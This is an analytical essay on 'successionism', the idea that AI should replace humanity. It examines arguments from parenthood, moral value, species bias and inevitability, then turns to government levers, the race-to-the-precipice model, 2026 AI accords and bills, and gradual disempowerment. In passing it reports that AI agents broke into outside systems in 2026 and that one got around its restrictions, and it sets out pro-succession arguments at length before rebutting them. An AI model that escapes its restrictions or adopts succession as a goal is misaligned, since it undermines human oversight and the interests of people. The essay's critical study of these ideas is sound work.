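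Torres divides the plan into two steps. People first create or become a "posthuman" species, and that species then replaces humanity. Torres calls accepting only the first step the "coexistence view" and considers it implausible, because ordinary people would be useless in a world run by far more capable beings and would still use land and energy that those beings could put to other purposes.

The complaint about the word is fair, but the prediction is weaker because it assumes that powerful beings get rid of whatever is useless to them. Rich societies support many people who produce nothing, and they keep nature reserves, though humans have also driven plenty of species to extinction for their land. Torres's evidence about individuals is also uneven. Torres cites Sam Altman's view that people can survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Amodei's remark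 that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits. Both statements show an interest in transformation. Torres adds the step from transformation to extinction, and concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

Consent is a better test than technology of whether a plan would replace humanity. If one person replaces her failing brain piece by piece and lets her neighbours carry on as before, she has changed only herself. The plan becomes a succession when the people who change deprive those who don't of a future. A biologist at the New York symposium described that version to Samuel. The biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of humans to make it through.

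### The argument from parenthood

The oldest argument is that intelligent machines are humanity's descendants, because people made them and they learned from people. Good parents want their children to surpass them and do not insist on controlling them for ever. On this view, humans should likewise let machines grow up and inherit. An AI company researcher at the symposium thought the family connection was strong enough to make human extinction acceptable. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from text that people wrote.

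Sutton uses the comparison with children to argue against safety measures. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. But parents can usually rely on a child to have human feelings and limited strength, and developers can't rely on an AI system to have either. OpenAI ended the July break-in at Hugging Face by shutting down several hundred of its agents, which is close to pressing Sutton's button. If OpenAI had been unable to do that, it would have had to persuade the agents to stop.

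Patel raised a stronger objection with Sutton, that being someone's descendant doesn't make a successor good. The Nazis were human too, Patel said, and nobody who expected the next generation to be Nazis would feel comfortable giving them power. Patel also thought the comparison with children supports trying to shape what AI systems value, because parents teach their children honesty without planning their careers. Sutton wondered whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted much of this, and added that any change should be voluntary.

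Inheritance also works differently in families, where children normally inherit from their own parents, and only when those parents die. Under the argument, all of humanity would leave everything to the creations of a few companies, though most people would presumably rather leave it to their own children. Sutton might reply that family is partly a matter of attitude. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If so, the argument has little force against anyone who chooses to see them as strangers.

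### The argument from greater value

Faggella's flame belongs to an argument that doesn't depend on kinship:

1. What matters morally is good experience, or some other kind of value, whoever has it.
2. AI minds could have far more of it than humans can.
3. They could therefore do more good with the resources that people now use.
4. So people should let AI take humanity's place.

Philosophers take the second premise seriously. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, argues that digital minds might far exceed humans along several dimensions. The simplest is number, because a digital population could in principle be millions of times as large as the human one, whereas it is hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life. Speed could be another. Minsky thought that machines might think a million times faster than people, in which case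 half a minute would feel to them like a year.

All of this assumes that the machines feel something. If they don't, replacing humanity would put out the flame that Faggella wants to pass on. Page told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Minsky also dismissed the question. He thought every supposed proof that machines cannot feel assumes what it sets out to prove, namely "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He wrote that people would certainly call a machine conscious if they saw it get itself out of difficulties by trying one approach after another.

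Minsky may be right that no one has proved machines can't be conscious, but that doesn't show that they are. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) claim only that some digital minds might be sentient or have other grounds for moral status. The 2026 break-ins showed that AI agents already switch strategies when one fails, but this has not settled whether they feel anything.

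A successionist can answer that even a modest chance that AIs are conscious is enough to justify a handover. Suppose AI minds would get 1,000 times as much value as humans from the same resources if they were conscious, and there is a one in ten chance that they are. Giving them everything has an expected value of 100, against 1 for leaving everything with humans. But the gamble also has a nine in ten chance of producing a universe in which nobody feels anything, and nobody could reverse it. The multiplier of 1,000 is also a guess. Even someone who accepts both numbers has good reason to wait, because a century spent studying consciousness is short compared with the billions of years at stake. Kulveit adds that humanity could become much wiser, and would then be better placed to decide on a handover.

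The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. If the machines were certain to be conscious and people kept 1 per cent of all resources, the total value would be about 990, compared with 1,000 if the machines had everything. Greater capacity for value is therefore a reason to make room for AI minds, but almost no reason to remove the last people.

Someone who wants to maximise total utility would still want the last 1 per cent. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the "utility monster" as an objection to this view. The monster gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, so a theory that counts only total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory, or to add rights that no gain in total utility can override. A strict utilitarian can reply that intuitions about such a monster are unreliable because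 nobody has encountered one.

Samuel objects to ranking species from a cosmic point of view. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This explains why people needn't apologise for caring about their own future, but it doesn't show that an AI's experiences would count for nothing, because they would be valuable to the AI.

### The charge of species bias

Page's insult draws on the idea of "speciesism", a word from the debate about animals that means giving less weight to a creature's interests merely because of its species. Successionists extend it to machines, arguing that being made of silicon is no more a reason to discount someone's pain than skin colour is, so a preference for humans is a prejudice. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs would not be the eternal seat of moral value, and he told his symposium that it would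 be silly to tie morality for ever to "23 chromosomes".

The premise is reasonable if machines can have interests. However, equal consideration has never required one group to disappear for the benefit of another. People who opposed racism wanted others to have the same rights as themselves, and nobody asked them to hand over their countries and die out. If it is wrong to ignore a machine's interests, it is also wrong to ignore those of the eight billion people alive now, most of whom want to go on living and have some say in what happens to them. The charge of bias is therefore a much better argument for sharing the world with conscious machines than for letting them succeed us.

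Successionists can reply that nobody would have to die early, because people might have fewer children each generation until only machines remained. This would fit Sutton's wish that the change be voluntary. But it is hard to see how a succession could be voluntary for everybody. If nine people in ten chose to have no children, the remaining tenth would still have descendants with a claim to the future, and someone would have to override them to complete the replacement. Kulveit argues that because most humans want their children to inherit the future, the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also denies that people alive today have any right to make an extinction-level decision for all future people.

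Sutton is uneasy with this way of thinking. He told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, that the current situation is "pretty bad", and that nobody should feel entitled to decide how the distant future goes. He recommends that people concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can control. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could rightly have thought the tsar was a bad ruler and still have wanted to know what kind of change the revolutionaries were offering before supporting it. People who build a successor to humanity are also shaping the distant future more than anyone else, so Sutton's objection to deciding how it goes applies most strongly to them.

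### Inevitability and approval

Sutton also has an argument that succession will happen whatever people think of it. He set out four steps to Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

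Patel agreed with all of them. The second and third are plausible if research continues. The first is true, but governments have sometimes restrained a technology without agreeing on much else, as they did with biological weapons. Sutton's argument requires the stronger claim that they could never restrain this one for long. The fourth describes relations between humans and other animals better than it describes human society, where the people who control governments and armies are rarely the cleverest. A superintelligent system might be different, especially if it could make plans that no human could follow. Sutton's argument assumes that people could not build such a system and still withhold property, weapons and authority from it, which is an open question.

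Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome the result. Sutton (2026) makes that inference in *The future of AI*, a talk given in Los Angeles on 10 February. The abstract presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitable things can be bad. Death is inevitable, for example, and doctors still try to postpone it. Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics has the same gap, because a law about what matter tends to do doesn't imply that people should help it happen. If the law is as strong as he believes, it will happen without their help.

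Joy's answer to Moravec, that societies can refuse an outcome they dislike, applies here too. Joy told Salon that people had deliberately designed the American Constitution and the economic system. That shows societies can design institutions, but not that they can jointly hold back a profitable technology, which is harder.

In a more careful version of the argument, Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that he was only trying to be realistic and ask how people should feel about it. That is coherent, but it gives people a reason to work on making the successors good, which many AI safety researchers already want to do. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then use it to support the much bolder claim that whatever form is likely to come first will be good.

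The belief that a development is inevitable can also help bring it about, because officials who think nothing can stop it have no reason to spend money or political capital on trying.

### Why such ideas might spread

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why it might spread whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as competing for people's minds. An idea can succeed by relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their other beliefs conflict.

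People who build advanced AI have a conflict of this kind. Most of them know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they are helping to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines could make human skill and effort pointless, and fear ending up on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all of this at once by letting them see themselves as heroes, the loss as progress, and the catastrophe as the birth of humanity's successors. Kulveit notes that people more commonly feel better by believing that the risk is small or that it is best for responsible people to build advanced AI first.

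He expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work close to the most advanced AI, and to grow as the technology improves. He also thinks chatbots may spread the ideas. Some chatbot characters win users' protection and attention by claiming to be conscious, while AI companies train their products to appear harmless and content.

Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If successionism turned out to be more common inside AI laboratories than outside, his explanation could account for that, but it could equally be because people who already liked the idea of artificial minds chose to work there. The pressure of fast progress also cannot explain where the idea came from, because Moravec was writing about mind children in 1988, when the best robots could barely find their way around a room.

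A commenter on the essay objected that much the same analysis could apply to the AI safety movement, whose members might also enjoy seeing themselves as heroes. The commenter thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads. The commenter has a point, since a comforting belief can still be true. The psychological account is more useful as a warning to anyone who finds that a new argument excuses the work they are already paid to do.

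### How many people agree

The best-known estimate of how many successionists there are comes from Jaron Lanier, a founder of virtual reality technology and a critic of Silicon Valley. Landymore reports that Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". He said many AI researchers feel that people can't be trusted on the subject because a "mind virus" makes them favour humans over AI. Lanier knows the industry well, but his estimate is an impression and he gave no figure.

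Samuel judges that the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant, and Faggella's joke to Carson implies that he also thinks they are unpopular. Minsky found a similar gap between scientists and the public on the milder question of extending human life. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences in the 1990s, at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, and they asked whether living five hundred years wouldn't be boring. His scientist friends had few such doubts. These were informal polls about long life, so they show only that scientists and the public may want quite different futures.

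To get a firmer number, a survey would have to ask separately about AI replacing humans, humans becoming machines, and humans staying in control. It would also have to distinguish what people hope for from what they expect, since some laboratory staff expect a handover without wanting one. Public signs of sympathy are a poor substitute for such a survey. Vox mentions that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, but someone can do that just because they want faster growth and lighter regulation.

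A small number of believers could still matter. In her summary of an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs can affect decisions for all of civilisation. The guest list in New York is some evidence that successionist ideas reach such people. It is weaker evidence that they agree, since Carson also attended.

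## Whether governments would carry out, permit or prevent a planned succession

A few engineers might build a successor to humanity, but they could not give it control of the courts, the power stations and the army unless governments helped or at least stood aside. Moravec wanted machines to inherit the future, but he also wanted governments to keep the machines obedient and make them pay for human comfort.

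### Moravec's pension plan

Moravec set out the plan in his 1998 book *Robot*, after describing most of it in earlier essays and interviews. The plan starts by giving people an income. Fully automated companies would still make profits, but people without wages could not buy what the companies made. In a 1995 answer recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he proposed to "levy a tax on corporations" and pay the proceeds to everyone as lifetime social security. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the American pension system would soon need subsidies from general taxation anyway. Governments could then lower the retirement age in steps, starting with workers who had lost their jobs to automation, until people retired at birth. *The Age of Robots* also mentions an alternative from James Albus, a government automation expert, who wanted every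 citizen to own shares in trusts that owned the automated industries.

In the second part of the plan, Moravec proposed to build obedience to the law into robot companies' motives, perhaps by including the whole body of corporate law, with its human rights and antitrust provisions. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's fictional "Laws of Robotics", which make robots protect and obey people. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might interpret the rules creatively, so lawmakers would need time to adjust them. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or by force. Robots would have no vote, and people who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines would have to give up their votes and pensions and leave Earth, with a severance payment to set up home in space.

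Moravec expected succession to come later and mostly away from Earth. He thought freely growing superintelligence was too dangerous for Earth but could expand through space from about 2100.

Joy quotes Moravec's *Robot* as saying that humanity's main job in the twenty-first century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries". Moravec wanted those industries to cooperate with human law, which he expected voters to use to protect their pensions. Out of context, the quotation could sound like a plan for governments and robot makers to replace people together. Moravec hoped machines would eventually succeed humanity, but in his scheme he does not ask any government to bring that about.

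The scheme has weaknesses, and Moravec saw some of them. Companies could move to countries with lower taxes, so he told Blair that the scheme would take "a little bit of human collusion", with international rules from a body like the United Nations or the World Bank. People's ownership of the companies might also mean little. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a notice of the book, describes robot corporations "owned only nominally by people".

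A deeper problem is that the companies' customers would also be the voters who decided what the companies' built-in laws required. Moravec expected the companies to study their customers closely and manipulate them "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company that could influence voters could get the law changed instead of breaking it. According to Elon University's record of the 1995 interview in which he called the system unstable, he thought writing these laws would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

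### Steering without stopping

At Stanford in 2000, Moravec said that the possibility of stopping the new technologies was "essentially zero" and that people would settle some of the choices about using them by trial and error. He cited a 1980s slogan from American industry, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), however, he says people would do better to "roll with the punch" and steer the machines' evolution than to try to stop it. He thinks stopping it became practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first farming civilisations began to compete.

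These two claims are hard to combine. A government that wants only obedient machines has to stop anyone from building disobedient ones, which might be cheaper or more capable. If competition prevents governments from stopping a profitable machine, it should also prevent them from enforcing obedience, unless obedience costs very little or the main countries enforce it together. Trial and error would work for tax rates, which a parliament can correct the following year, but governments might not get a second chance to correct the motives of superhuman companies.

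### What each lever would do

Governments can influence machines in many ways besides taxing them, and most of their powers could be used in either direction.

| Lever | Use that would help machines succeed humanity | Use that would hinder them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Subsidise automation and tax wages more than machines | Tax automated industries and pay people an income |
| Energy and land | Give data centres and robot factories first claim on both | Reserve both for human needs and cut off systems that escape control |
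| Procurement | Buy systems that run public services without staff | Buy only systems that officials can override and replace |
| Military command | Let machines decide when to use force | Require a human order |
| Legal personhood | Let AI systems own property, sue and eventually vote | Keep property and votes for humans |
| Liability | Protect developers from claims | Make developers pay for the harm their systems do |
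| Bans | Forbid people to shut down or restrict autonomous machines | Forbid systems above a certain capability |

Some tax systems already encourage automation, though no government designed them to replace humanity. Suppose a worker takes home $40,000, taxes on her wages bring the firm's cost to $60,000, and a robot could do her job for $50,000. The firm saves $10,000 by buying the robot, even though the robot costs $10,000 more than she takes home. The state loses $20,000 in revenue, less any tax it collects on the firm's extra profit.

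A tax on robots could remove this advantage. *robots technological change and taxation* (2017) reports the objections of Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who called such a tax "protectionism against progress". He pointed out that governments had never taxed cash machines or word processors for doing human work, and expected robots to raise the demand for labour by making the economy more productive. His argument is reasonable as long as people can do something that machines can't do more cheaply. It fails in the fully automated economy Moravec had in mind, where new industries would use more robots rather than hire people.

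Governments can control machines more directly through energy and land, because machines need both and officials can refuse permits or cut off a site's power. That control would weaken if machines ran and guarded the power stations. Governments could also lose control through procurement. If an agency dismisses the staff who know how to do a job, it cannot easily switch off the machine that replaced them, even if its contract allows it to.

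Granting or denying legal personhood is the government power most specific to succession, because a successor must be able to own things. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not propose one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Under such laws an AI can't own a factory in its own name, but a company can still own one and do whatever its AI recommends.

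Military command may matter most, because whoever commands the armed forces can overrule a court or a regulator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies do (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An army could hand over decisions this way even if no general wanted to give up command.

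### Why states might help without wanting replacement

Governments have ordinary reasons to use these levers to favour machines. They want growth, tax revenue, stronger armies, and a way to care for ageing populations with fewer workers. Moravec told Blair that towns already compete for industries that employ few people, because those industries pay taxes, and compared this to a town supporting itself with a prison. A state funded by such taxes depends less on its citizens' work, which could weaken their influence over it.

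Rulers have a strong reason not to plan succession, because they would be among the first to lose power. A president, party leader or general who handed authority to machines would have to persuade or force other powerful people to give up theirs too. In a democracy, the plan would also have to survive several elections. A dictator could move faster, but dictators are among the people least willing to give up power.

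A ruler might be an exception if he believed that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, or expected to become one himself. An old ruler with no heir he trusts might also prefer to hand power to an AI that promised to continue his policies. One such ruler could do great harm, but he would still face other states that had not agreed to be replaced. Rivalry between states is therefore an obstacle to a planned succession, although it also gives every state a reason to build more powerful machines.

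### When safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team *i* has a capability *cᵢ*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *cᵢ* − *sᵢ* wins. If team *i* wins, its AI causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − *sᵢ*.

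A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both know this. The leader wants to be careful, but if it is too careful, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own precautions. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity, (*c₁* − *c₂*) / *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) that level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With half as much enmity it is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In the second case, the leader's victory is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the other team. To win the race itself, that team would have to cut its safety below 0.2,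 which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are random and *μ* is 1. In the middle column, teams do not even know their own capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
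| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with more teams because the leader usually has a smaller lead. More enmity also raises the risk because losing seems worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that knowledge increases the danger too. A larger *μ* lowers the risk because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The model also explains why governments resist regulating alone. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, if both teams had to keep to a safety level of 0.9, the more capable team would win with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the rule applied only to the more capable team, the other team could win with a safety level just below 0.7. The chance of disaster would still fall from 80 to about 30 per cent, but the regulated team would be certain to lose. With full enmity, it would prefer its original one in five chance of winning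 safely.

Real races differ from this model in important ways. The model has a single finish line and one winner, and each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. In practice, some safety work makes a product more useful, and a company that causes a scandal may lose customers. The model's teams also know how dangerous their choices are, whereas real developers disagree about this, and the teams cannot negotiate or stop. Most importantly, the disaster in the model is an accident, and none of the teams wants machines to replace humanity. The model therefore supports the claim that competition between states could make replacement more likely, but not the claim that states would plan it.

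### What governments have steered before

Past attempts to restrain a technology are evidence about Moravec's "essentially zero".

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, because they give a state an enormous advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. A 1968 treaty, international inspections, export controls and American promises to defend allies all helped limit the spread, and South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built. But the first attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, and the nuclear powers had built up about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. They have since cut the total to roughly 12,000.

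Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is a more encouraging case. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. The scientists postponed the technology for less than a year and made it safer to develop, which is closer to what Moravec meant by steering than to what Joy meant by relinquishment.

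Human cloning looks more like a technology that governments refused. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries prohibited cloning to produce a child. Nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. But the bans were easy to maintain, because few people wanted a clone and the method was unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A similar norm did not stop the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018. A court there later sent him to prison.

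These cases show that Moravec was too pessimistic about the chances of slowing and shaping a technology, but not that governments could permanently refuse one as profitable as AI. Advanced AI has some of the features that made nuclear weapons controllable, since training it requires rare chips and large, power-intensive data centres that inspectors could find. But companies and armies want AI far more than parents ever wanted human cloning, and anyone can copy a finished model, both of which make control harder.

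### Company pauses and a voluntary accord

AI companies slowed themselves down in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent got around its restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

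These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, at considerable cost. But the companies chose when to stop and resume, and rivals had no duty to wait. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. This is much like the race model, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

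The American government has mostly relied on such promises. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. On 29 September he and six companies signed a one-page accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

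Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of the accord. Companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking, and to have an internal team check the monitoring. Outside auditors check both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results and makes the company fix any problems. Nobody outside the company can enforce these promises, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

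According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed at a White House meeting on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice. But the accord deals with models that misbehave, which matters for accidents, and doesn't limit how much work or authority people may hand to models that behave well.

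A new federal task force could lead to firmer rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which has 120 days to report to the president. Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, and also covers the dangers of excessive regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has already told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

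Existing law may matter more than the accord. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to compel AI executives to testify and hand over documents in its investigation of the industry. The task force is also considering how existing liability law could apply. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that victims can identify and prove, but little reason to avoid a gradual transfer of control that harms nobody in particular.

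### The European Union and Congress

The European Union has stronger powers than the United States. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to demand information from makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also order a maker to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice that companies can use to comply with the act lists loss of control among the risks they should manage. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from developing and using it elsewhere. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

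Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they proposed to prohibit superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

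This would be the most direct step against succession that any legislature has considered. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody wanted it to replace people. The definition is so broad that the ban might cover some models already on sale, if a court found that they match people at a wide range of mental tasks. The bill would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek agreements abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass and that Congress has so far done little to restrain the industry.

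Pressure grew in November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence and arguing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause and a ban that "can't wait until 2027", while Sanders appealed to the "new Democratic majority" after the midterm elections. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to intervene. The essay is good evidence that a leading AI executive publicly rejects succession, but weaker evidence that his company will act differently.

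Any ban would have to overcome the president's opposition. VOA reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. He also said the United States opposes any globalist regulation that would "control or stifle" it.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, could remove some of the pressure to race. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that they would hold talks by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expects them to exchange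 methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would limit how far a state could hand its most important power to machines. However, VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither country has explained how the other could check that it is complying, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as taking part.

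The race model suggests being careful about what the two sides share, because detailed knowledge of each other's capabilities could make them cut more corners on safety. Sharing warnings about accidents, however, could prevent a misunderstanding and reduce enmity, and tests that both sides trust could eventually support a common minimum level of safety. So far the dialogue has given the two countries a way to talk, but they are still competing for the lead.

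### Little steering in either direction

None of these decisions commits a government to machine succession. A state seriously preparing for it would eventually have to let machines own property, exercise public authority and command force without human approval. Those changes would be hard to hide, because courts, officials and soldiers would have to act on them. Officials could privately favor succession without leaving such traces, so the record is better evidence against a plan in progress than against the existence of officials who hold that view.

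Governments' limited efforts to steer AI point away from succession. American and Chinese leaders say humans should keep command of their armies, the European Commission can take a model off the market, and some members of Congress want to outlaw systems that could disempower humanity. But most American measures are voluntary, the military agreement is unwritten, and the proposed ban has little chance of passing soon. The same governments still promote AI for growth and national power.

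Governments are therefore much more likely to permit replacement than to carry it out. Officials justify promoting AI mainly by citing prosperity and the fear of falling behind. If those reasons led to replacement, it would happen gradually and without a plan.

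## How many separate decisions could add up to replacement

The passage that most troubled Joy in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is an early description of drift, or replacement without a plan.

The writer imagines machines that can do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, while society would become so complex that nobody could run it without them. At that stage the machines would be in effective control, and people couldn't switch them off because doing so "would amount to suicide". He doesn't suggest that people would hand over power voluntarily or that the machines would seize it.

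Readers of the book learn that Theodore Kaczynski wrote the passage only when they turn the page. One of his bombs gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy condemned Kaczynski's actions as murderous and "criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. He compared the scenario to other unintended consequences, such as the resistant bacteria that came from overusing antibiotics. When Joy raised the idea of humans merging with robots, the computer designer Danny Hillis simply said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but people who get used to each change are also less likely to stop the next one.

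Kaczynski explains why people might come to depend on machines, but not why the machines would then stop serving them. A patient with a pacemaker depends on it and can't safely switch it off, but it still serves her by keeping her alive.

### How being needed has protected people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has protected people more than their deliberate efforts. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. If AI did the work instead, both kinds of influence would weaken, even if every AI system did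 exactly what its owner asked.

In the economy, businesses depend on people as workers and as customers who spend their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay because someone employs her. If AI systems take over all these jobs, including hers, she loses her wages and the coffee business no longer has a commercial reason to serve her. In 2023, Critch and Russell described how this process could end, with automated companies trading mainly with one another and having no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

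Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies this way, because those that insist on close human supervision will be slower. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, since a company can copy a trained system, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow wage and safety laws for people but few equivalent rules for AI. Expectations could also speed up the change. If students think a profession will soon disappear, fewer will train for it, and employers will need AI more.

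The speed of replacement through competition alone would depend on how much companies gain by letting AI make their decisions. Suppose companies that do this produce a tenth of all output and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 5 per cent. They would take about 94 years to reach nine-tenths of output, or about 21 years if they grew by 30 per cent a year. Managers would probably copy successful rivals much sooner, but a small advantage would at least leave governments time to respond.

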